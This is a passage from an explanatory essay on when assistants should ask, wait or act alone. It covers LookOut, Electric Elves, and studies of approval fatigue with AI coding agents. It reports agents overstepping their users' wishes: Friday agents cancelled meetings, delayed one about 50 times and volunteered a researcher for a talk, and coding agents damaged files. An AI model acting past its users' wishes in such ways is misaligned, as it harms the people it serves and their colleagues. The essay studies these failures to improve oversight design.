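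The time until the user would otherwise look is harder to estimate, because it can depend on the alerts. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) had people turn off their email alerts for a week. Some then checked their inbox less often, and others more often. A user who keeps checking for new email may be no less distracted than before. While alerts were on, only about a quarter of them made people switch to their email immediately, but people still valued knowing what had come in.

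### Waiting until the user is free

One way to reduce interruptions is bounded deferral, which holds an alert until the user is free or a maximum delay has passed. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani examined how long people stay busy, using 4,803 busy spells from 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The employees had defined "busy" themselves, with rules based on their computer activity and nearby conversation. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two.

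The team then compared the arrival times of a working week of email for two of their colleagues with each person's busy spells. Immediate alerts would have interrupted one person 20 times during busy spells and the other 80 times. Delaying alerts by up to four minutes would have reduced these numbers to 4 and 0, respectively.

These are large reductions for a small delay, but the team calculated them from logs, and the two people did not work with delayed alerts. The rules may also have ended some busy spells too early. If "busy" depends on which program is active, a spell can end when the user switches windows while still thinking about the same problem.

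A better signal may be a breakpoint, the boundary between two units of a task, such as the moment after finishing a paragraph. *Oasis* (2010) cites experiments in which holding notifications until a breakpoint helped people resume their work faster.

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, derived the best maximum delay. When an alert reaches a free user, the only loss is the waiting cost, which is the loss that builds up while the message goes unread. When it reaches a busy user at the deadline, the cost of the interruption comes on top. At any moment, another second's wait is worthwhile if

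loss from one more second of delay < chance that the user becomes free in that second × cost of interrupting.

If busy spells last 43 seconds on average, the chance that one ends in any given second is about 1 in 43. If an interruption costs $1, each second of waiting saves an expected 2.3 cents. Delaying the email in the earlier example loses 3 cents a minute, or 0.05 cents a second, so the software should wait. It should interrupt only for messages where delay loses more than about $1.40 a minute.

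If the two sides of this comparison never change, a deadline has no purpose, because the software should either interrupt at once or wait until the user is free, however long that takes. A deadline helps when the loss from waiting grows slowly at first and then faster, as it does for a reminder about a meeting at three o'clock.

In practice, the chance of becoming free changes with how long someone has been busy. Someone who has been busy for ten minutes is probably not in a typical 43-second busy spell and may stay busy for much longer. Achloptas and Horvitz calculate the deadline once, when the message arrives, but acknowledge that real software could keep revising it.

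### Silence now, help later

The running example's utilities for doing nothing suit a one-shot decision, in which the system treats silence as final and does not plan for what it will do later. But LookOut can stay silent now and still help in five seconds, when it may know more. Tang and colleagues therefore count the chance to observe further and step in later as part of the value of silence.

For the vague message, doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.60 and asking immediately has an expected utility of 0.80. Suppose that 90% of users who want the calendar soon start a reply, and only 10% of the others do. If LookOut waits and the user starts a reply, the goal probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and LookOut should open the calendar, for an expected utility of 0.90. If the user doesn't start a reply, the probability falls to 0.1, and LookOut should do nothing, for an expected utility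 of 0.76.

The two cases are equally likely, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.83, or 0.82 if the delay lowers utility by 0.02 for a user who wants the calendar. Both values are higher than the expected utility of asking, and the user never has to answer a question. The one-shot comparison ranks silence well below asking because it omits 0.22 of the value of silence.

The alerting formula can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the email is certainly urgent and each minute of delay loses 9 cents. An alert now costs 73 cents and saves the $1.80 that would be lost by leaving the email for 20 minutes. But if the user is likely to start browsing in two minutes, waiting until then loses 18 cents and the alert costs 19, for a total of 37 cents, about half the cost of interrupting now. To allow for this, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel let the designer measure the delay until the next moment when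 an interruption would cost almost nothing, instead of until the user next looks at the inbox.

A designer can correct a one-shot comparison by raising the utility of silence, here from 0.60 to 0.82. This requires estimating what the software will see next and how it will respond. If no more evidence is coming, or the chance to help is about to pass because, for instance, the user is closing the message, the utility returns to 0.60, the value that treats silence as final.

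### From question to habit

So far *c*, the utility lost by asking, has been the same for every question. But people get tired of questions, so Fleming and Cohen made bother depend on earlier interruptions. If earlier questions have raised *c* from 0.1 to 0.2, the range in which LookOut should ask shrinks from 0.167–0.875 to 0.333–0.75. At 0.3, the range is only 0.5–0.625.

Tired users may also stop reading the questions, which makes their answers less informative. The clearest recent evidence comes from AI coding agents, which run many commands to write software and often ask permission before each one.

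Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run commands. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

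The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check still misses 11%. The announcement gives no figure for how often the check blocks harmless commands, so readers can't weigh its misses against its false alarms.

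The formula for imperfect answers shows how much this habit lowers the value of a question. Suppose LookOut's users always accepted a calendar they wanted, but refused an unwanted one only 13.6% of the time. The peak value of an answer would then fall from 0.343 to 0.343 × 0.136 = 0.047, less than half the original cost of asking. Fatigue therefore makes questions less worthwhile both by raising *c* and by lowering the value of the answer.

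Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that clicking something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster. People underreport carelessness, so it may be more common than these figures show.

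About three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it depends on recognising which requests are risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

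In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect that warning people about the dangers will make them read every request.

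Asking users to write rules in advance may not help much either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) tested this with 113 people supervising a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to answer questions, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what they had requested. Their rules blocked fewer of these actions than either case-by-case approval or automated review.

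Habitual approval can also mislead software that learns from its users. LookOut treated people's actions as evidence of what they wanted. An agent that treated responses to permission requests this way might infer from a hundred hurried clicks that the user is happy with every action of that kind. Salerno and colleagues recommend against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect only fatigue.

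Experienced users tend to supervise an agent rather than approve each action. In an earlier study by Anthropic, reported by The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to CFA UK's summary of the same study, experienced users did so in over 40% of sessions, and they also interrupted the agent more often. Like correcting a wrong guess, interrupting takes effort only when something seems wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, but it isn't clear from these counts how many of the questions were worth asking.

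### Three requests, one question

If each question makes the next one more tiresome and less informative, software should save its questions for the cases where they help most. A simple way to do this is to limit how many it can ask. Suppose LookOut can ask only one question today and has three decisions to make: whether to open the calendar for the vague message, whether to open it for a clearer one, and whether to send Bob a reply accepting his invitation. The user loses 4 units of utility if the reply is unwanted, compared with 0.8 if the calendar is.

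| Decision | Goal probability | Best choice without asking | Value of an answer | Value minus *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, vague message | 0.5 | Do nothing | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Calendar, clearer message | 0.8 | Open it | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Reply to Bob | 0.9 | Send it | 0.40 | 0.30 |

If there is no limit on questions, LookOut should ask all three, since each answer adds more expected utility than the 0.1 lost by asking. If it can ask only one, it should ask about the reply, even though its estimate of what the user wants is most certain for that decision. It should then do nothing about the vague message and open the calendar for the clearer one.

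In practice the decisions come one at a time. If the clearer message arrived first, LookOut would use its only question for a gain of 0.06 and have none left for the reply. To avoid this, it can require the value of an answer to exceed *c* by a fixed margin. With any margin between 0.20 and 0.30, LookOut would ask only about the reply. If it could ask two questions, a margin between 0.06 and 0.20 would select the right two.

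Tang and colleagues derive this margin as the shadow price of a limited budget, which is roughly what one more question would be worth. They allow separate budgets for interruptions, questions and losses of privacy, each with its own shadow price. The designer has to set these shadow prices from a typical day's decisions and then check that the software stays within its budgets. If the margin is too low, the software runs out of questions early in the day, and if it is too high, the software makes mistakes that its unused questions would have prevented. Actions that require the user's permission fall outside this calculation, because the software needs that permission however tight the budget is.

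Fewer and larger questions may also get more thoughtful answers. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of its requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands. But a plan also gives users something they can judge, and they see far fewer plans than command requests.

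## Planned sequences of handing over control

If a user ignores LookOut's question about lunch, only that user loses anything. An assistant that serves a group has a harder problem, because waiting for an answer may delay the meeting for everyone.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, criticised earlier methods for choosing only once between deciding alone and handing the decision to a person. Under these methods, software that hands over a decision keeps waiting even if the person is out of reach and will never answer. If it decides alone to avoid the delay, it may decide badly. The methods also ignored the harm a delay does to everyone else. Failures in a system they used themselves led them to propose planning the whole sequence in advance: who decides first, for how long, and what the software does if no decision comes.

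### Electric Elves

Electric Elves was a team of software agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher in the group had an agent called Friday, which tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings, offered its user as a speaker and ordered lunch. Friday could reach the user through a dialog box on a workstation, a Palm handheld computer or a mobile phone.

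Friday's most frequent and hardest decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. If the user was late and Friday had given no warning, the other attendees wasted their time. If Friday delayed the meeting needlessly, it disrupted their schedules. The user usually knew the answer, but Friday could not keep asking.

The first version used C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, instead of comparing expected utilities. A decision tree is a branching series of simple tests on recorded facts. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes two trees for each user. One predicted what the user would want done, such as delaying the meeting by five minutes, and the other predicted whether the user would want Friday to ask first. The facts included the number of people attending and the user's current location.

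Five people tried this version for two weeks, and the paper gives results for two of them. One user's agent stopped making mistakes after ten meetings, and that user let it decide everything alone. The other user's agent kept making mistakes, apparently because the user responded differently to each meeting, and that user didn't let it decide anything.

A more serious problem soon appeared. If Friday had learned to ask about a decision, it waited indefinitely for the reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers therefore added a time-out. If the user did not answer within five minutes, Friday acted on its own. They then ran the system around the clock, and it made four bad mistakes:

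- It cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- It cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, when the time-out forced Pynadath's agent to choose.
- It delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- It volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, after another bad generalisation and another time-out.

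### What a LookOut-style comparison could have prevented

Comparing expected utilities could have stopped Friday from cancelling the meeting with the director. Wrongly cancelling such a meeting does far more harm than asking an unnecessary question, so Friday should have needed to be almost certain before it cancelled without asking. LookOut should likewise be almost certain before it replies to Bob. But the comparison also needs a sensible probability. If Friday had generalised so badly that it was 99% sure the user wanted to cancel, it might have cancelled even with a very high threshold.

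Preventing the unwanted presentation probably didn't require a planner either. When the five minutes ran out, Friday could have compared volunteering its user with staying silent. Staying silent would have done little harm, since users typically took about two days to decide whether they wanted to present.

The weekly research meeting is less clear-cut. A second comparison at the time-out would probably have stopped Friday from cancelling, but leaving the meeting as it was might have kept everyone waiting for Pynadath. A short delay would have been better, since he might have replied in that time. A delay has little value in itself, so Friday could assess its worth only by evaluating what might happen next. Scerri and colleagues recommend such a delay for both the research meeting and the presentation.

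The 50 delays needed planning most. Each five-minute delay looked reasonable because it was a small nuisance compared with keeping people waiting in a room, but together the delays came to about four hours. If Friday had counted its earlier delays and treated each new one as more annoying than the last, a one-shot comparison would eventually have ended the series. But it would not have shown at the start that one long delay was better than many short ones.

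### Writing down a strategy

A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of steps that either give a decision to a person or a program, usually for a limited time, or change the arrangements around the decision, for instance by postponing a meeting. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

Scerri and colleagues write these steps as letters. With H for the human user, A for the agent and D for a change such as a postponement, some possible strategies are:

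| Strategy | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The agent decides at once |
| H | The agent asks the user and waits indefinitely |
| H(5)A | The agent asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides |
| HDHA | The agent asks, postpones the meeting, gives the user more time, then decides |

In cases where Friday's first version had learned to ask, it followed H, and adding the time-out changed this to H(5)A. The second version therefore already had a planned sequence, but it used the same one regardless of how important the meeting was or where the user was. In Scerri and colleagues' model, H(5)A does well when the agent decides about as well as the user, but very badly when the user's decisions are ten times as good.

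Four inputs determine the expected utility of a strategy.

1. **Decision quality** is the expected utility of a decision by the user or the agent, before subtracting anything for delay.
2. **Response time** is a probability distribution over how long the user will take to answer. Friday's developers estimated an average of five minutes for a dialog box on the user's workstation and an hour for a message to a Palm.
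3. **Waiting cost** now depends on how long the decision remains unmade. It rises slowly before a meeting and quickly once people are in the room, up to a deadline after which further delay does no more harm.
4. **Postponement** has a cost of its own, and it reduces the waiting cost that follows. If Friday delays a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next few minutes of waiting cost only as much as they would have 15 minutes earlier.

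Write Q(A) and Q(H) for the quality of the agent's and the user's decisions, and W(*t*) for the waiting cost after *t* minutes. If quality stays the same over time, then

expected utility of A = Q(A) − W(0)

expected utility of H = Q(H) − average waiting cost when the reply comes

expected utility of H(*T*)A = P(reply by *T*) × (Q(H) − average waiting cost when the reply comes) + P(no reply by *T*) × (Q(A) − W(*T*)).

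The average in the last formula covers only replies that come before *T*. Scerri and colleagues write these averages as integrals over the possible reply times. Their basic formulas have no separate cost of asking, but the version Friday used adds one for each way of contacting the user.

### Ten minutes before lunch

Suppose it is 11:50, the user is due to meet Bob for lunch at noon, and an assistant must tell Bob whether the user is coming. The utilities are the same as for the vague message: 0.6 if the assistant makes its own best choice and 0.9 if the user decides, with asking lowering the utility by 0.1. The user takes ten minutes to reply on average and is as likely to reply in any one minute as in the next. Waiting does not lower the utility until noon. After that, Bob is alone at the restaurant, and each minute lowers it by 0.08.

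If the assistant decides at once, the expected utility is 0.60. If it asks, there is a 37% chance that the user still hasn't replied by noon, and in that case Bob waits another ten minutes on average. Asking and waiting indefinitely therefore has an expected utility of

0.9 − 0.1 − 0.37 × 10 × 0.08 = 0.51.

A one-shot choice between these two options favours deciding at once. But the assistant can also ask, wait until noon and then decide for itself. Under that strategy, H(10)A, the expected utility is

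0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.69.

Asking is the best first step only because the assistant plans to take the decision back, which it should do at noon if no reply has come. As with a delayed alert, waiting another minute is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the loss. The expected gain is the chance of a reply in that minute multiplied by Q(H) − Q(A), or about 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The loss from waiting is zero before noon and 0.08 a minute afterwards.

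Now suppose the assistant can also move lunch to 12:15, which lowers the utility by 0.1. If the user hasn't replied by noon, the chance of a reply in the extra 15 minutes is 78%. At noon, postponing lunch and then deciding at 12:15 if there is still no reply has an expected utility of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for deciding immediately. Adding the option to postpone raises the expected utility of the whole strategy from 0.69 to 0.74.

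At 12:15, however, the assistant is in the same position as it was at noon. If another postponement has the same cost, it looks just as good, and so does the next one, which is how a meeting can move 50 times. Planning ahead doesn't prevent this, because postponing again is the best strategy when every postponement has the same cost and the user is always equally likely to reply. The cost should rise with each postponement, because Bob will mind the third change of time more than the first. In this example, a postponement is worthwhile only if its cost is below 0.23. If the first costs 0.1, the second 0.2 and the third 0.3, the assistant should postpone lunch at most twice.

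Scerri and colleagues prove that, for any number of postponements, some combination of decision quality, response times and waiting cost makes that number the best. They also show that asking and waiting indefinitely can be best when waiting costs build up slowly enough.

### Choosing the next step with an MDP

Comparing complete strategies by hand soon becomes impractical, especially if the user moves about and response times change. Friday's second version used a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that specifies the situations the agent might be in (states), what it can do in each (actions), the chance of each next state (transition probabilities), and how good or bad each step is (rewards). The computer uses these to work out a policy, a table of the best action in every state.

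For the lunch, a small MDP might move in steps of five minutes, with a 39% chance of a reply in each step. The calculation works backwards. At noon, without the option to postpone, the assistant should decide for itself, which has an expected utility of 0.6. At 11:55, if it has already asked, waiting has an expected utility of

0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.6 = 0.72.

At 11:50, asking has an expected utility of

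0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.69,

which is better than the 0.60 for deciding at once. So the policy is to ask at 11:50, wait at 11:55 and decide at noon, the same strategy as before.

The policy can also cover a user who is away from the office. If replies take an hour on average, a question sent at 11:50 has only a 15% chance of being answered before noon, and asking it has an expected utility of 0.55, so the assistant should decide without asking. A fixed strategy such as H(5)A can't distinguish between a user who is away and one who is in the office.

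Friday's MDP had 2,800 states for each meeting, mostly because it divided time finely. Each state included who had control, whether the user had replied, where the user was, and how long remained until the meeting. Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend. The transition probabilities covered the user's movements as well as replies, since someone who is still away from the department shortly before a meeting is unlikely to be on time.

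Friday received a reward if a meeting took place, and a larger one if its user was there. It received penalties for keeping people waiting, for changing the time and for contacting the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a dialog box. The penalty for changing the time depended on how many people the change affected and how often Friday had already rescheduled the meeting, and it was infinite from the fourth change onwards. Scerri and colleagues say that Friday avoided long series of delays because one large delay had a higher expected utility than many small ones, but the infinite penalty would have ruled out 50 delays anyway.

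They also varied the penalty for rescheduling and counted the states in which the resulting policy asked the user. Friday asked most often at intermediate penalties. When the penalty was low, its mistakes did little harm, so it could decide alone. When the penalty was very high, Friday could safely rule out rescheduling. Similarly, LookOut's question is most valuable when acting and doing nothing look equally good.

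### Seven months of meetings

About ten people used the new version of Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and their Friday agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. The agents usually made at least half of these delays on their own, and people made the rest.

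None of the four bad mistakes happened again. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent very few emails saying a meeting would start late, because the agents did it for them. Users could also forbid certain actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime.

Some users came to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. People also felt they had less privacy because the agents posted their locations on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later retrospective, lists privacy, office social norms and the question of when an agent should decide alone among the project's main lessons.

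The developers were among the users. Tambe and Pynadath suffered three of the four early mistakes, and Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues (2002), in *Electric Elves*, write that the system "assisted us in routine tasks". People who have built a system know what it can do and have reasons to put up with its faults. No one used the old version alongside the new one for comparison. The deployment is good evidence that planned handovers can work in an office for months without a disaster, but much weaker evidence that they work better than a well-designed one-shot rule, because the version they replaced had no expected-utility rule.

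Scerri and colleagues compared strategies by calculating the expected utility of each from rough estimates of the four inputs. In the table, the user takes an active part in the small meetings and mainly listens in the large ones. The units are arbitrary.

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Friday's MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
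| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding at once (A) has a value of 14.8, waiting indefinitely for the user (H) has a value of −277, and asking the user before taking the decision back has a value of 41.9. Adding a postponement raises the value only to 42.05. Choosing only once between A and H would mean picking A and missing nearly two-thirds of the available value.

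The enormous losses under H, such as 277 and 2 × 10¹⁷, are calculated rather than measured. They come from the assumption that the loss from waiting rises exponentially, so a few very long waits dominate the average. The ranking of the strategies is therefore more informative than the gaps between them. Waiting indefinitely is the worst strategy in every row, and asking before taking the decision back is best or close to it. For a large meeting with the user away, asking first is no better than deciding at once, because a quick reply is so unlikely.

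The last column shows what Friday did when the user stayed in one place. It often began with two delays to reduce its uncertainty before asking, which the simpler calculation doesn't represent. After any such delays, it followed the strategy with the highest calculated value in every row, counting the one tie as a match. This confirms that the MDP did what its designers intended, but it doesn't test their estimates, since both calculations represent the same view of the problem.

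### Wrong answers and busy people

Friday's MDP assumed that the user's replies were always correct. That is reasonable for a question about the user's own plans, but less so when the person directs a team and can't see everything its members see. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe dropped this assumption in *RIAACT* (2008). Their planner adds an optional step in which the agents and the person spend time trying to resolve a disagreement before anyone carries out the decision.

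It also treats time as continuous. An MDP with long time steps may miss the right moment to hand over a decision, and one with very short steps has too many states to solve quickly. In one example, agents with control of a decision should pass it to the person if more than 3.9 seconds remain before the deadline. If the person has control but still hasn't decided with 3.6 seconds left, the agents should take it back.

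Schurr and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation in which six agents control fire engines and a person decides how to divide them among burning buildings. The person has made a decision that the agents rate as bad, and the fires will spread in 8.7 seconds. The planner saved more buildings than either always accepting the decision or always rejecting it. Its advantage shrank when disagreements took longer to resolve, because the fires were more likely to spread first. The person was simulated too, so the results don't show how real commanders would respond when software questions their orders.

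Friday's planner also considered each decision separately. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a user who receives many questions at once will answer each more slowly, so the best strategy for one meeting may not be the best for ten. The problem grows when a few people supervise many machines. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applied transfer-of-control strategies to a few people working with many unmanned aircraft. A separate software agent took each open decision from one member of the group to another until a person answered or the agent made the decision itself.

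### LookOut as a strategy

Scerri and colleagues tested whether their model applied beyond Electric Elves by using it to analyse other people's work. In one experiment they analysed, Goodrich and colleagues had compared four control systems for remotely operated robots as the operator gave them less and less attention. The model correctly predicted the general pattern, that neglect harmed performance less when the robots could do more by themselves. However, Scerri and colleagues had set at least one of the model's inputs using the experiment's findings.

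They also analysed LookOut. In their terms, opening the calendar and doing nothing are both strategy A, because the software makes the decision in either case. Asking is strategy H. If waiting does no harm, their model gives the same choices as Horvitz's. As the harm from waiting increases, asking becomes less attractive, and the best option can change even if the goal probability stays the same. They conclude that Horvitz's method would need changes to handle situations in which delay matters, including many that involve teams.

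Scerri and colleagues also say that LookOut does not deal with the possibility that the user may not reply in time. This is true of its utilities, since Horvitz's two utilities of asking contain no separate term for silence. But its interface did handle silence, by withdrawing unanswered questions. In the new notation, LookOut followed H(*T*)A, where the final A always meant doing nothing.

The omission can change what LookOut should do. Suppose only half of users answer, whether or not they want the calendar, and waiting for an answer does no harm. If LookOut does nothing when a user doesn't answer, as Horvitz designed it, the range of probabilities that the user wants the calendar for which it should ask shrinks from 0.167–0.875 to 0.333–0.636. The range shrinks because a question is less useful when half the users ignore it, and doing nothing afterwards is a poor choice when the user probably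 wanted the calendar.

If the user doesn't answer, LookOut could instead take the action with the highest expected utility, as Fleming and Cohen's rule assumes. It would then ask when *p* was between 0.333 and 0.75, and open the calendar after a silence if *p* was above 0.571. When *p* is 0.7, LookOut should therefore ask, then open the calendar if the user doesn't answer. If it must treat silence as a refusal, it should open the calendar immediately.

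## When a single comparison is enough

A one-shot comparison looks further ahead than its name suggests, because LookOut's utility of asking already includes the value of the calendar that opens after a "yes". The one-shot rule therefore makes the same choice as a full plan whenever one fixed number for each option captures everything that follows from it. That requires three conditions:

- Replies are prompt, or the designer can add their expected delay to the cost of asking, *c*.
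- The present choice does not alter later ones.
- Waiting brings no useful evidence.

When one of these fails, the repair is often much cheaper than a planner.

### Three kinds of reply

Suppose an assistant is handling the vague message "We must have lunch some time", which has a goal probability of 0.5, and sends its question to the user's phone. As before, doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.60, a correct answer adds 0.3, and asking subtracts 0.1. Each minute of waiting now subtracts another 0.01, until the user replies or the assistant stops waiting and does nothing.

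In the first case, the user takes five minutes to reply on average, and the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long the system has waited, so reply times follow an exponential distribution. Asking and waiting without limit gains 0.3 − 0.1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 over doing nothing. To account for the delay, LookOut's rule only needs *c* raised from 0.1 to 0.15, which narrows the asking range from 0.167–0.875 to 0.250–0.813.

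In the second case, replies take 60 minutes on average. Asking and waiting without limit now loses 0.4, and a time limit doesn't make asking worthwhile. Each minute of waiting loses 0.01 and has about a 1 in 60 chance of bringing a reply worth 0.3, an expected gain of only 0.005. The assistant should not ask, and the one-shot rule gives the same result because *c* is now 0.7. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile if replies take less than 20 minutes on average.

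In the third case, the user replies in five minutes on average if the phone is at hand, but there is a 30% chance that the user is away and will never reply. The average delay is therefore infinite, and if the designer adds it to *c*, the assistant will not ask. If the designer averages only the replies that do arrive, the assistant asks, then waits forever whenever the user is away. Both results are wrong, because the best plan is to ask, wait about 12 minutes, and then do nothing.

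| Reply times | Ask and wait without limit | Best plan | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes on average | 0.15 | Ask and wait without limit | 0.15 |
| 60 minutes on average | −0.40 | Do not ask | 0 |
| 30% never reply, the rest take 5 minutes on average | Unlimited loss | Ask, give up after 12 minutes | 0.02 |

To find the 12 minutes, write *a* for the chance that the user is away, *m* for the average reply time of a user who isn't, *w* for the waiting cost per minute and *V* for the value of an answer. Asking and waiting up to *T* minutes then gains

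(1 − *a*) × (*V* − *w* × *m*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)) − *a* × *w* × *T* − *c*.

The first term is the gain from a user who is there, and the second is the waiting wasted on one who isn't. The gain is largest at

*T* = *m* × ln[(1 − *a*) × (*V* − *w* × *m*) / (*a* × *w* × *m*)],

which is 5 × ln(0.175 / 0.015), or 12.3 minutes. Limits between about 5.5 and 24.5 minutes make asking better than doing nothing. A five-minute limit, which the Electric Elves developers tried first, would be slightly too short to justify the question. If the chance that the user is away were above about 37%, the assistant should not ask at all.

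Only the third case needs a time-out, because it is the only one in which silence changes what the assistant should do next. In the first case, waiting another minute has an expected gain of about 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and a loss of 0.01, however long the user has been silent, so the assistant never has a reason to give up. In the second case, the comparison is also constant, but waiting is unfavourable from the start. In the third, each silent minute makes it more likely that the user is away. After 12 minutes, the chance that the user is there falls from 70% to 17%, and the expected gain from another minute from 0.042 to 0.01, which only just covers the loss.

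Even here, LookOut doesn't need a planner. A designer can work out the time limit once and add a fourth option, "ask with a 12-minute limit", with an expected utility of 0.62. LookOut then chooses this option over doing nothing by comparing expected utilities as usual.

### When to take a decision back

Scerri and colleagues prove a general result about time-outs, which they call Lemma 1. It compares a strategy that ends with a person in control with the same strategy followed by the agent taking the decision back. The version with the extra step is better if, at some moment before the deadline,

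expected waiting cost when the reply comes − waiting cost so far > Q(H) − Q(A).

The left side is the future loss from waiting for the person, and the right side is how much better the person's decision would be than the agent's.

In the first case above, the left side is always 0.05 and the right side is 0.3, so the assistant should never take the decision back. In the second, the left side is always 0.6, so the assistant should take it back at once, which amounts to not asking. In the example of lunch with Bob, the user's reply rate was also constant, but the waiting cost jumped from zero to 0.08 a minute when Bob arrived at the restaurant at noon. The left side was then 10 × 0.08 = 0.8, so that assistant needed a time-out.

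Scerri and colleagues conclude from the lemma that if the chance of a reply stays constant and waiting costs do not accelerate, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should leave it with the person indefinitely. This holds even when the total waiting cost could be high, because the expected cost of further waiting never changes. A time-out therefore needs a reason, such as a waiting cost that accelerates or a reply that becomes less likely over time. Their model of Electric Elves assumed exponentially rising costs and constant reply rates, so only the first reason applied.

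The lemma can be used to decide whether to add a time-out, but not how long it should be. In the third case, waiting forever would cause an unlimited loss, so the condition already holds in the first minute, but the assistant should still wait 12 minutes.

### Looking one step ahead

Choosing how long the time-out should last is a problem in optimal stopping, the mathematical theory of when to stop a process that may still bring a benefit. The simplest method is the one-stage look-ahead rule: stop as soon as stopping now is at least as good as continuing for one more stage and then stopping. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* sets out when this rule is optimal.

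The one-stage rule can err only by stopping too early, since looking further ahead might show that continuing is better. If it recommends continuing, that is right, because at least one way of continuing does as well as stopping. The problem is "monotone" if, once the rule recommends stopping, it will recommend stopping at every later stage, whatever happens in between. In a monotone problem with a final stage, the one-stage rule is optimal, and looking further ahead gives the same result. This usually holds without a final stage too, under some further conditions. *Infinitesimal Look-Ahead Stopping Rules* (Ross, 1969) proves a version for continuous time, in which the rule looks ahead by a vanishingly short interval.

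One of the chapter's examples is about fishing, and with a single fish in the lake it is the same problem as waiting for a single reply. The angler should leave once

chance of a catch per minute × value of the fish ≤ cost of a minute.

Comparing only one minute ahead is optimal if the chance of a catch per minute stays constant or falls over time. This holds in all three reply-time cases, so planning further ahead would not improve on the 12 minutes given by the one-minute comparison.

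The one-stage rule fails if the chance of a reply rises. Suppose the assistant has asked a question and then learns that the user is in a meeting for another ten minutes and won't look at the phone until it ends. After the meeting, replies take five minutes on average. No reply will come in the next minute, so under the one-stage rule the assistant stops waiting. But waiting through the meeting loses 0.1 and waiting for the reply afterwards gains 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so continuing to wait has a net gain of 0.15.

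The assistant can avoid this mistake by comparing giving up now with waiting until the best single later time, instead of looking only one minute ahead. In this example, committing to wait 19 minutes has a positive expected value, 0.06, even if the assistant had to wait the full 19 minutes when a reply came early, so it keeps waiting. Ross showed that a rule of this kind is optimal in a wider range of problems than one that looks only a vanishingly short time ahead.

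### Questions that are useful only together

The second condition, that the present choice does not alter later ones, fails when one question leads to another. Whether this matters depends on whether later questions are more or less useful than earlier ones.

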